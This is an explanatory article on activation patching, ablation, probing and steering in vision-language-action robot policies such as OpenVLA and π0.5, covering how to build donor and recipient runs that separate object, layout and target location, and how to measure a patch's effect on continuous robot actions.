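# Activation patching and steering in vision-language-action robot policies

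## How a vision-language-action policy works and what it means to patch one

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most start out as a vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of images and text to relate the two, and are then trained on recorded robot demonstrations to output movements. The network learns the steps between an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and a motor command, rather than following steps an engineer wrote. If the arm goes to the wrong object, engineers therefore have no separate object detector or path planner to inspect. They have to examine the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute.

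Activation patching and steering are two ways of finding out what a network's activations do by changing them. In patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. In steering, the researcher sets or shifts activations by a fixed rule to push behaviour in a chosen direction, without copying from a second run. Both techniques were developed on language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) present their experiments as the first attempt to use such tools on large robotics models. The techniques are attractive partly for diagnosis and partly because a change to an activation takes effect while the robot is running and needs no retraining.

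### From an instruction to seven numbers

Many of the experiments use OpenVLA, an open-source policy with 7 billion parameters. Suppose an apple lies on a table in front of a robot arm and someone types "pick up the apple". *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a design in which the input passes through a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

The vision encoder divides the 224-by-224-pixel camera image into 256 patches and computes two vectors for each patch. One comes from a network called SigLIP, whose features carry more of the meaning of a scene, and the other from DINOv2, whose features carry more spatial detail. The encoder joins the two vectors, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the format that the language model uses for words. From then on, each image patch is a token like any other, with one position in the sequence and one vector at that position.

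The instruction also becomes tokens, and the whole sequence enters Llama 2, the language model that makes up most of OpenVLA's backbone. (A VLA policy's backbone is the pretrained vision-language model inside it.) Llama 2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that all work on the same set of vectors. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information between positions, so after several layers the vector that began as the word "apple" may also hold information from other positions. Researchers use patching experiments to investigate which of the vector's contents affect the arm.

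OpenVLA outputs seven tokens, one after another. Three give the change in the hand's position, three give the change in its orientation, and one controls the gripper. Since a language model can only output entries from its vocabulary, the developers took the range of each of the seven numbers in the training data, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and divided it into 256 equal bins. They overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with one token per bin. If forward movements ranged from −2 to +2 centimetres, for example, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. Decoding converts each token back into a number from its bin. The arm then moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

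OpenVLA takes only a single image and the instruction as input at each step (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so it keeps no record of earlier steps.

### Regression and flow matching

Generating an action token by token is slow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps OpenVLA's backbone but changes how it outputs actions. The model takes in empty placeholder tokens for the whole action, lets every position attend to every other, and fills all the placeholders in one pass. A small network called the action head maps the final vectors to continuous numbers instead of bins. Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted numbers and those in the demonstration.

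π0.5 divides the work between two networks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, combined a backbone based on PaliGemma, another vision-language model, with an action expert: a separate, smaller network of about 300 million parameters that reads the backbone's activations and generates continuous actions. The arrangement goes back to an earlier policy, described in *π0* (2024).

The action expert works by flow matching, which generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several passes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the training rule in a compact form. Let $x_1$ be the movement in a demonstration and $x_0$ a sample of random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two and asks the network for the direction that leads from the noise to the movement:

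$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v^{\star} = x_1 - x_0, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network's prediction $v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$ depends on the current mixture $x_t$, on $t$, and on $o$, the activations that the backbone computed from the images and the instruction. To produce an action, π0.5 starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each moving the current values a little way along the predicted direction. The result depends on the starting noise, so the same images and instruction can produce somewhat different movements.

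The backbone and the expert each have 18 layers. At every layer, the expert's action tokens can attend to the backbone's image and text tokens, but the backbone's tokens cannot attend to the expert's. A change inside the backbone can therefore affect the robot's movement only through these attention links, and a change inside the expert cannot affect the backbone.

Other policies arrange attention differently. The action expert of GR00T N1.7, Wulff and Cangelosi's second subject, has cross-attention layers (layers that attend only to the backbone's output), and by default it attends to the instruction's tokens only in every fourth layer. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) compares π0.5 with two newer policies, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, in which the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens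 attend to each other, so a vector at an image position may already contain information about the word "apple". Patching the image tokens is therefore a different experiment in π0.5 than in the other two policies.

### Action chunks, rollouts and LIBERO

OpenVLA computes one action per image. Many later policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes, wholly or partly, before the policy takes in a new image. The original OpenVLA would need 56 passes in a row to predict eight actions of seven numbers each, which is too slow in practice, but OpenVLA-OFT needs only one. In simulation, Kim and colleagues predicted eight actions at a time and executed all eight before the next image. π0.5 predicts 50 actions at a time. Black and colleagues' household robots take 50 commands a second, so each chunk covers one second of movement. For simulated experiments with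 a single arm, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses π0.5 with the same seven-number action as OpenVLA, again in chunks of 50.

A rollout is one attempt at a task. At each step $t$, the policy $\pi$ computes an action $a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell)$ from the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. The action changes the state of the world, and the new state produces the next observation $o_{t+1}$.

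Many rollouts in this field take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and VLA researchers have since adopted it as a general test. It has 130 tasks, grouped in suites, with 50 human demonstrations each. Every task in LIBERO-Spatial is to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two identical bowls, so the robot can identify the right one only by its location. LIBERO-Object has a different object to pick up and place in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement fixed and varies what the robot has to do with them. The remaining 100 tasks mix these demands, and ten of them, which need longer sequences of actions, form LIBERO-Long. The simulator counts a task as successful once all its listed conditions hold, such as "the bowl is on the plate".

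Kim and colleagues report that their changes raised OpenVLA's average success rate on four of the suites from 76.5% to 97.1%. Such figures show that a policy works, but they are a coarse measure for studying its internals. A patch could shift the arm's path by several centimetres without changing the success rate.

### Activation patching in a language model

Activation patching is easiest to follow when the model's output is a word. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark and has the answer "Paris".

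1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one token position replace the activation with the saved one. Everything after that point computes as usual from the altered value.
4. Compare the outputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference for the comparison. A logit is the raw score that the model assigns to a possible next word, and the difference is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Suppose it is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The patch has moved the difference six of the eight points from its corrupted value to its clean value, so the replaced activation holds much of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third step for every layer and position gives a map of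 where that information is.

When both inputs are valid instructions, "donor run" (the run activations are copied from) and "recipient run" (the run they are copied into) are clearer terms than "clean" and "corrupted". For example, the recipient run might have the instruction "pick up the apple" and the donor run "pick up the banana", with both fruits on the table in each. A researcher could copy the residual stream at the position of "banana" in the donor run into the position of "apple" in the recipient run, then check whether the predicted movement now leads to the banana. LIBERO-Goal provides such pairs, since its tasks share a scene and differ in the goal.

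The direction of a patch determines what a successful result shows. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were *necessary* to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If an output needs two components to be right at once, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If one of the two is enough, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither mattered.

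A patch can only detect what differs between the two inputs. In the Colosseum example, it will find where the model handles the landmark but miss whatever makes the model answer with a city, because both prompts call for one. A successful patch at a late layer also doesn't mean that layer does the computation, since the copied activation already contains the results of every earlier layer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that using a different output measure or corrupting the input differently could lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model are important.

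### Ablation, attention knockout, probing and steering

Papers on robot policies use patching and several related methods, so it helps to be precise about what each one can show.

Ablation removes an activation without putting another input's activation in its place. The crudest form sets a whole layer's output to zero, and a milder one substitutes the average over a dataset. If the robot then fails, something in that layer mattered, but it could have been anything, such as the identity of the apple, the position of the arm, or the ordinary scale of the numbers that later layers depend on. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because zero has no special meaning inside a network and tends to push it further from the conditions it was trained under. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In some language models, when researchers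 disable one component, another compensates for part of the lost effect (about 70% of it in one case).

Attention knockout cuts a connection between token positions and leaves the activations at both ends in place. The researcher sets the attention score between chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero, so no information passes directly between them at that layer. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses this method in OpenVLA to stop the action tokens from attending to the image tokens or to the instruction. This tests whether the policy needs the connection, but not what information the connection carries. Information may also have passed between the two positions at an earlier layer, a limitation acknowledged in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), an earlier study that used the method. Instruction content that has already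 spread to other tokens can still reach the action after the direct connection is cut.

Probing reads a policy's activations without changing them. The researcher trains a small model, often a linear one, to predict some property, such as the target object, from recorded activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the policy may not use it. In *STAGE* (2026), for example, a probe could read semantic information from OpenVLA's activations. The researchers then patched layer 16 in 100 cases with activations from a run with a different target. On average, the patch moved the action by 1.135 units, not much less than the 1.290 units between the original action and the one for the other target. But the patched action was 1.344 units from that other action, slightly further away than the original had been. The patch therefore disturbed the movement without redirecting it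 toward the other target. *STAGE* presents this as a preliminary check, with one layer and one patching strength, and rightly does not conclude that the policy ignores the information.

Steering intervenes with a value that the researcher chooses. Häon and colleagues looked for individual neurons whose outputs pointed toward words such as "fast" or "up", and held those neurons at a constant value while the policy ran. They note that they intervened because matching neurons to words doesn't by itself establish a causal link to behaviour. If the arm speeds up, the neurons can affect speed, but this doesn't show that they control it in ordinary operation, because the policy may never produce that constant by itself. Patching is safer in this respect because it inserts a value from a real run, though that value may not fit the run that receives it.

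### What a robot adds

All of this applies to VLA policies, with two complications. The first is that the output is a movement. In a language model, researchers can compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris", but no single score represents "toward the apple" in seven numbers, let alone in a chunk of 50 actions. They have to decide what counts as moving toward the banana, and separate the patch's effect from the rounding introduced by OpenVLA's bins or the random noise π0.5 starts from. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* handles the noise by using the same sample in every run of a comparison.

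Patching is also complicated because each output alters the next input. A patch's one-step effect is the change in the predicted action while the observation stays fixed. Its episode effect includes everything that follows once the robot has moved. Suppose a patch at a single step shifts the hand two centimetres toward the banana. OpenVLA has no memory, so nothing of the patch remains inside the network at the next step. But the new image shows the hand two centimetres closer to the banana, and the unpatched policy computes its next action from that image.

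## Choosing donor runs that separate object, scene and location

Suppose an apple lies on the left of a table and a banana on the right. The recipient run has the instruction "pick up the apple", but when a researcher patches in activations from a donor run, the predicted movement goes right. The copied activations could have encoded "banana". They could equally have encoded "go right", in which case the arm would have gone there whatever lay on that side. If the fruits were the other way round in the donor run, the activations could also have encoded that layout, and the policy would still be reaching for the apple, but in the wrong place.

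A policy that passes "banana" along and then finds the fruit can cope with a banana that someone has moved, while one that passes along a location it learned in training will reach for an empty spot. Ordinary demonstrations do little to distinguish the two because, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out, an object and its location vary together in training. Researchers have to build pairs of runs in which object and location vary independently.

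### A causal model of a reach

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* describes the task with a small causal model, separate from the neural network. The layout $V$ maps each object to its location. $S$ is the object that the instruction requests, $G$ is the target location, and the output $Y$ is the location that the action aims for:

$$G = V(S), \qquad Y = G.$$

In the example, $V(\text{apple})$ is left and $V(\text{banana})$ is right. The instruction sets $S$ to apple, so $G$ is left and the arm reaches left.

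The hypothesis is that some activations in the policy play the role of $V$, others of $S$ and others of $G$. The test is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as running a model on a base input while fixing some variables at the values they would have under a different source input. A researcher can do this on paper with the small model and get a predicted reach. Patching is the same operation on the network. Writing $r$ for the recipient run and $d$ for the donor run, the three predictions are:

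$$Y^{V} = V_d(S_r), \qquad Y^{S} = V_r(S_d), \qquad Y^{G} = V_d(S_d).$$

If a patch transfers only the layout, the arm goes to where the recipient's requested object is in the donor's scene. If it transfers only the request, the arm goes to where the donor's requested object is in the recipient's scene. If it transfers the target location, the arm goes where it was going in the donor run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods on language models, uses the same logic. It gives each causal variable its own set of input pairs, and the correct answer for a pair is whatever the small causal model outputs after the interchange.

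### Three comparisons with an apple and a banana

Keep the recipient run as it was: apple left, banana right, "pick up the apple". Three different donor runs give three comparisons.

In comparison A, the donor run swaps the positions of the fruits and the instruction names the banana, which is now on the left, so the donor run also reaches left. If the patch transfers $S$, the recipient run's object becomes the banana, which is on the right in its own scene, so the arm reaches right. If the patch transfers $V$, the object is still the apple, but the apple is on the right in the donor's layout, so the arm again reaches right. Only a transfer of $G$ leaves the arm reaching left. Neither run reaches right by itself, so a rightward reach after the patch can't be a copy of the donor's movement and must result from the policy combining information from both runs.

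Comparison B is the simplest to build because only the request changes, from apple to banana. Transferring $S$ or $G$ sends the arm right, and transferring $V$ does nothing because both runs have the same layout.

In comparison C, the instruction is "pick up the apple" in both runs, but the apple and banana swap places. Transferring $V$ or $G$ sends the arm right, where the recipient's scene has the banana. Transferring $S$ changes nothing because the requested object is the same in both runs.

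| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor scene | banana left, apple right | apple left, banana right | banana left, apple right |
| Donor instruction | pick up the banana | pick up the banana | pick up the apple |
| Recipient run reaches, unpatched | left | left | left |
| Donor run reaches, unpatched | left | right | right |
| Predicted reach if the patch transfers $V$ | right | left | right |
| Predicted reach if the patch transfers $S$ | right | right | left |
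| Predicted reach if the patch transfers $G$ | left | right | right |

A redirected reach in any one column rules out one variable and leaves two possible. A reach that stays on the left is consistent with one variable, but also with a patch that had no effect. Two columns would be enough if each patch fully transferred exactly one variable. Real patches often move the reach only part of the way, and a token position may hold traces of more than one variable, so the third column is a useful check on the other two.

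The three comparisons still leave one ambiguity. If a patch transfers both $V$ and $S$, the recipient run has the donor's layout and the donor's request, so it computes $V_d(S_d)$, which is also the prediction for $G$. A patch that replaces every token position at once therefore cannot show whether the policy had already computed the location or whether a later part of the policy computed it from $V$ and $S$. Patching the image tokens without the noun, or the noun without the image tokens, and using the same positions in all three comparisons avoids this problem.

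Research on vision-language models gives some reason to expect that the choice of comparison matters. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) patched models that answer questions about the relative position of two objects. One set of inputs swapped the objects' locations, and another reversed their roles in the question. When the inputs were pictures, patching the visual tokens restored the answer best after a location swap, while patching the words for the two objects worked best after a role reversal. Testing only one set would have understated the role of either the visual tokens or the object words.

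### Patching the backbone or only what the action expert reads

The researcher also has to choose where to write the donor's activations. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses two kinds of site. A backbone patch replaces the residual stream $z$ at layer $\ell$ and token positions $T$, and all later layers recompute from the altered values. An interface patch replaces only $C_j$, the information that block $j$ of the action expert reads from the backbone, and leaves the backbone's own computation alone:

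$$\text{backbone: } z_{\ell,T}^{\,r} \leftarrow z_{\ell,T}^{\,d} \qquad\qquad \text{interface: } C_{j,T}^{\,r} \leftarrow C_{j,T}^{\,d}.$$

Suppose we patch the noun token at an early layer in comparison A. After a backbone patch, the later layers process "banana", and there are still plenty of them left to locate the banana in the recipient's image. After an interface patch at the same layer, the backbone still processes "apple", so the reach won't change unless the expert can use the early-layer representation of "banana" itself. A backbone patch therefore tests whether information at a site affects the action by any later route, while an interface patch tests whether the expert uses the information from that site directly. If an interface patch has no effect, the information may still be present at that layer.

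In the study's three policies (π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2), the expert reads from every backbone layer. A backbone patch at layer 12 doesn't change what the expert reads from earlier layers. Those values still come from the recipient and may pull the action back toward the apple.

For the interface, the researchers patched single connections and windows of three neighbouring connections. The windows can catch information that the expert can read from any of several adjacent layers. The researchers also ran the reverse test, patching every connection except one or three. They replaced the backbone's hidden states in MolmoBot and the keys and values passed to the expert in MolmoAct2, which are the two sets of vectors that an attention layer computes from hidden states.

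Attention masks determine which patches can have an effect. In comparison B, the two runs have identical images. The image tokens in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 cannot attend to the instruction, so their activations are the same in both runs and patching them changes nothing. A zero in that cell confirms that the code works but provides no information about the policy. In π0.5, image tokens can attend to the instruction, so their activations can differ between runs and the same patch can have an effect.

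### Lining up the tokens

Patching requires matching each donor position to a recipient position. This is easy for images, since a camera picture always gives the same number of tokens in the same order. But the tokens match by place in the picture rather than by object, so the token that covers the apple in one run may cover the banana in the other. This is useful when the aim is to transfer a layout. With two cameras, however, patching only one view leaves the other showing the old layout, and the policy receives contradictory evidence.

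Text is more awkward to patch because "apple" may be one token and "tape measure" two or more, which shifts the position of every later word. One approach used on other models is to choose prompts that differ in a single word. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) does this for a language model by replacing a noun, verb or adjective. Prompts with the same number of words can still have different numbers of tokens, because models split words differently. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs one image with two prompts, such as "Should I stop?" and "Should I go?", and therefore checks for each model separately whether a pair is suitable for patching a single token.

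If the prompts must differ in length, the experimenter can map token positions in one to positions in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts with fixed section markers. It matches the markers, then maps the positions between them proportionally, so that an activation from the constraints section of one prompt is patched into the constraints section of the other. Within a section, an activation from a noun may still be patched into the position of an article.

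An easier option in robot policies is to patch only a part of the sequence whose length never changes. When two runs have sequences of different lengths, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* overwrites the 50 positions of the action chunk and leaves the image and instruction tokens alone. The patched positions then align exactly, but because they belong to the part of the network that produces the movement, the experiment can no longer show what information the noun token carried.

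*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* groups tokens by their role: the image tokens, the target noun, the stretches of prompt after it, and the final position or positions from which the model reads out the action. These groups suit the causal model because $S$ should begin at the noun and $V$ in the image. Grouping obscures differences between tokens within each stretch. For MolmoAct2, the researchers then searched for the smallest set of text tokens that preserved most of the effect in comparison C.

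### Holding everything else still

A clean pair of runs differs only in the request, the layout or both. The researchers therefore started every run in a comparison from the same robot state and used the same noise sample for paired runs. If the donor's arm started ten centimetres further right, the donor's activations would also encode that position, and a rightward shift after the patch might reflect the arm's position rather than either fruit.

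The data come from real objects on a DROID setup, a standard arrangement of robot arm and cameras named after a large collection of manipulation recordings. The researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects in two left-right layouts each, which gives 26 scenes, and used one instruction for each object in a scene, which gives 52 inputs. Each input has exactly one partner in each comparison, so a comparison has 26 pairs, or 52 ordered pairs because each run serves as both donor and recipient. Comparisons A, B and C together have 156 ordered pairs. Each ordered pair is patched with eight noise seeds, so there are 416 patches for each combination of layer, token group and comparison.

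The study ran over 775,000 patches, which covered the sites thoroughly, but most of the repetition comes from reusing the same objects. The relevant sample size for generalising to new objects is therefore much closer to 13 than to 416. For the interface results, the researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling whole object pairs.

### Checking that the donor run goes where it should

The table of predictions assumes that an unpatched policy obeys its instruction, but many don't. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept scenes from LIBERO-Object fixed and changed the instruction to request another visible, reachable object. They tested four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Depending on the policy, the arm still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On a real robot, π0.5 went for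 the original object in 80.8% of trials and for the requested one in 10.8%.

A donor run of this kind is useless for comparison B. The instruction asks for the banana but the arm goes to the apple, so the predicted movement hardly differs from the recipient's. Even if the noun token encoded "banana", patching it would not redirect the reach. Someone who skipped the check might conclude that the noun doesn't matter at that layer, when the policy had ignored the noun in both runs. The scoring would also fail, because *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* measures each patch against the policy's movement in the recipient's scene when asked for the other object.

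Some test scenes are better than others for this purpose. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the scene alone was often enough for the policy to complete the task. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves several tasks, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Each pair should still be checked individually, rather than judged by these averages. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that under altered instructions, the policy sometimes grasped the requested object and sometimes the one it had learned to pick up in that scene.

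*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs to turn "left" into "right" and keeps only the pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. Mirroring wouldn't work for a robot because it would flip the arm along with the objects, so someone has to move the objects by hand or in a simulator. Results from filtered pairs describe only how a policy works when it follows the instruction, and those cases may be unrepresentative of a policy that rarely does.

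### Altered instructions without a second target

Wulff and Cangelosi built their pairs from text alone. They sampled 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations (LIBERO-10 is another name for LIBERO-Long) and altered the instruction in five ways while leaving the images and the robot state as they were:

- a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug"
- a more general term, such as "drinking vessel" for "mug"
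- an inverted direction, such as "right" for "left"
- an object absent from every LIBERO scene, such as a trombone or a kayak
- an empty string.

The donor run used the original instruction and the recipient run used the altered one. Activations were patched inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, just after each layer's attention step. The measure was how well the patched network's output matched the recorded demonstration.

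In the causal model, most of these alterations don't create a second target. A synonym should leave $S$ unchanged. A trombone has no location in the scene, so $V(S)$ is undefined, and an empty string provides no $S$. Only an inverted direction can point to another real place, as when "the left plate" becomes "the right plate" and both plates are on the table. But the score penalises the altered run for departing from the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly went to the right plate would look as bad as one whose behaviour had been disrupted. Wulff and Cangelosi claim to show whether and where language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly, and they suggest targets that match the altered instruction as future work.

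Their categories are also less clean than the labels imply. The synonym list includes "cabinet" for "drawer" and "kiln" for "stove", and the more general term for both "stove" and "moka pot" is "kitchen appliance", which doesn't distinguish them. Some of the measured sensitivity to rewording may therefore be a reasonable response to a changed or vaguer request.

The design covers verbs and directions as well as objects, and because only the text changes, samples can come from any moment of an episode.

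### Two locations at the first time step

Comparisons A, B and C have so far covered only the first time step, with two objects in two places. With only two locations, we cannot tell whether the activations that behave like $G$ hold a precise coordinate or something as coarse as "the left one". *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* notes that they might also hold a plan for a particular movement, since the causal model leaves out the path, the grasp and the speed. More locations would help, and the LIBERO-Object scenes that Jiang and colleagues used have six objects each, with the layout and robot state held constant. But an experimenter would first need a policy that follows instructions in those scenes.

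Patching is restricted to the first step because the runs soon diverge. At the start, both objects are in view and the arm is in the same position in every run. A second later, the arm reaching for the apple has moved left and the arm reaching for the banana has moved right. The wrist cameras then show different views, the gripper may hide one of the fruits, and the robot states no longer match. A patch between the runs at this point would transfer these differences along with the difference in the request. Once the gripper has closed on the apple, swapping the fruits would also require replacing the apple in the gripper with the banana.

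According to the study, clean pairs are possible only at the start of an episode. That seems right for A and C, but too strict for B. An experimenter can freeze any moment of an episode and change only the words, as Wulff and Cangelosi did. B is harder to interpret later in an episode, though. When the hand is already closing on the apple, it is unclear what movement "pick up the banana" should produce, and the policy may have seen few demonstrations that switch from one object to another partway through.

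## Measuring the effect of a patch on a continuous action

In the Colosseum example, the language model scored both "Rome" and "Paris" on every run, so the difference between the two scores could measure the patch's effect. Movements don't come with a natural pair of answers to compare. OpenVLA scores 256 bins for each of its seven numbers, but neighbouring bins represent almost the same movement, and π0.5 doesn't score alternatives.

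Researchers therefore have to construct the two alternatives themselves, usually by running the unpatched policy on each task. They then compare the patched movement with both results. There are several ways to do this, and a patch can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

### Normalized trajectory shift

The closest equivalent of the logit difference is the normalized trajectory shift, $E$, from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*. It compares three runs that share the same noise: the recipient run without the patch, the recipient run with the patch, and a reference run that has the recipient's scene but requests the other object. Forward kinematics, the calculation of where a robot's hand goes when the arm carries out given commands, turns each set of predicted actions into a path. If $u$ is the patched path minus the original and $w$ is the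 reference path minus the original, each with its positions stacked into one long vector, then

$$E = \frac{u \cdot w}{w \cdot w}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not move the path toward the reference, and 1 means the patch moved the path all the way there. The Colosseum patch, which recovered six of eight points, would score 0.75 on this scale.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each path has only one point, measured in centimetres. The original path ends at the apple, at (0, 0), the reference path ends at the banana, at (10, 0), and the patched path ends at (4, 6). Then

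$$E = \frac{4 \times 10 + 6 \times 0}{10^2} = 0.4.$$

The hand is about 7.2 cm from where it would have been, but $E$ measures only the 4 cm toward the banana. A path that ended at (4, −30) would also score 0.4, and one that ended at (0, 8) would score zero.

Because $E$ can miss sideways changes like these, the researchers repeated the interface patches with a second measure, the root-mean-square (RMS) displacement between the patched and original paths. For a path with $H$ positions $p_h$, the usual formula is

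$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert p_h^{\text{patch}} - p_h^{\text{o}} \rVert^2}.$$

$R$ counts movement in every direction and is never negative, so patches that push the hand in opposite directions don't cancel out when the researchers average over many patches. The strongest layers were the same on both measures in all three policies, which makes it unlikely that $E$ had missed a layer with a large sideways effect. But $R$ doesn't distinguish a 7 cm shift toward the banana from a 7 cm shift into the table.

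A broken movement can also get the same $E$ as a half-successful one. If the hand starts at (5, −10), equally far from the two fruits, and a patch freezes the arm, the hand stays there and $E$ is 50/100, or 0.5. A frozen arm gives 0.5 whenever the original and reference reaches are straight lines of equal length, which is roughly the case when two objects lie to the left and right of the hand. Freezing alone can't produce a value well above 0.5, but an arm that has only slowed down could produce 0.3 or 0.5.

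Averaging adds another ambiguity. If the mean over 416 patches is 0.5, every reach may have ended halfway between the objects, or half of them may have gone all the way while the rest did not change. Distinguishing these cases requires the distribution of individual values.

The formula also gives most weight to the points where the original and reference paths are furthest apart. If they are 1 cm apart at one point and 10 cm apart at another, the second point has 100 times the weight of the first. This is suitable for measuring where the hand is heading, but a change confined to the start of the movement has little effect on $E$. If the two paths are close together throughout, the denominator is tiny and a few millimetres of drift can produce a large $E$.

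### Scaled action distance

Working with hand positions means ignoring the wrist's orientation and the gripper. *STAGE* compares whole actions instead. Its distance between two actions $a$ and $a'$ divides the difference in each dimension $i$ by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that policy's actions in the dimension:

$$D(a,a') = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{7} \left(\frac{a_i - a'_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}.$$

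If forward movements have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm and one of the rotations has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, a change of 1 cm and a change of 0.04 radians are each 2 standard deviations. Together they give a Euclidean distance of about 2.8.

The main experiments changed the instruction rather than the activations, but the formula can compare any two actions. To decide how large a distance has to be to matter, the researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning and measured how much the action changed. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those changes. For OpenVLA, with instructions that name the target, the threshold was 2.285.

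The threshold is set so that about 5% of paraphrases exceed it. When the researchers changed the requested object instead, 6.8% of cases exceeded it, or about 41 out of 600, compared with the 30 expected from paraphrases alone. The median change was 1.199 for a new target and 1.067 for a paraphrase. OpenVLA's actions changed when the target changed, but hardly more than when only the wording did. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a median change of more than one standard unit might have looked like evidence that the policy was following the instruction.

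A threshold discards information, so the researchers also calculated the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen target change alters the action more than a randomly chosen paraphrase does. An AUC of 50% would mean no difference. OpenVLA scored 57.3%. Octo, another open-source policy, scored 92.9% on recordings from a real robot, so the measure can detect a strong response.

The thresholds range from 0.645 for Octo on the real-robot recordings to 2.798 for a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO tasks. A policy that reacts erratically to rewording has a high threshold, so a real response to a new target can fall below it. Paraphrases are also an imperfect control for a patch, since patching can disturb the network in ways that rewording does not. A closer control would patch in activations from a donor run with a paraphrased instruction.

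The distance has no direction, which is how *STAGE*'s patched actions could change without moving closer to the other target. For direction, the researchers used a separate test called ActCheck. It compares the three position components of the action, $v$, with the straight lines from the hand to the intended target, $g_t$, and to the competing target, $g_w$:

$$c_t = \cos(v, g_t), \qquad c_w = \cos(v, g_w).$$

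The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The action counts as aligned with the target if $c_t$ exceeds $c_w$ by a set margin, as going to the wrong target if $c_w$ exceeds $c_t$ by the same margin, and as ambiguous otherwise.

ActCheck measures where an action points, not whether the instruction changed it. When instructions identified the target by its position relative to another object, 54.5% of OpenVLA's actions were aligned with the requested object, but only 7.7% had changed by more than the paraphrase threshold. Most of the aligned actions had therefore changed no more than they could have from rewording the instruction. Researchers using ActCheck to evaluate a patch should compare $c_t - c_w$ before and after patching.

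### Override rate

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* measures activation injection, in which the researchers repeat a patch at every step of an episode with activations recorded from a donor episode. At each step $t$, they test whether the injected policy's action points more in the direction of the donor's action or of the recipient's:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{d}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{r}), \qquad \text{override rate} = \Pr\left[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\right].$$

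The condition after the bar excludes ties, which are steps where the two cosines differ by 0.05 or less. Excluding them makes sense because two tasks may both begin by, for example, lowering the hand, and an injected action that does the same is no evidence of which task it belongs to. But the rate then describes only the remaining steps. Ties made up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 and 60.0% for X-VLA, another flow-matching policy.

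The researchers also report a version that includes ties and counts every step with $\Delta_t > 0$ as an override. π0.5 stays at 99.6%, but OpenVLA-OFT falls from 96.4% to 77.9% and X-VLA from 99.8% to 39.5%. For X-VLA, 40% of steps were not ties, so if no tied step had $\Delta_t > 0$, the score would be 99.8% of 40%, or 39.9%. The reported score is close to this, so almost none of the tied steps seem to have counted as overrides.

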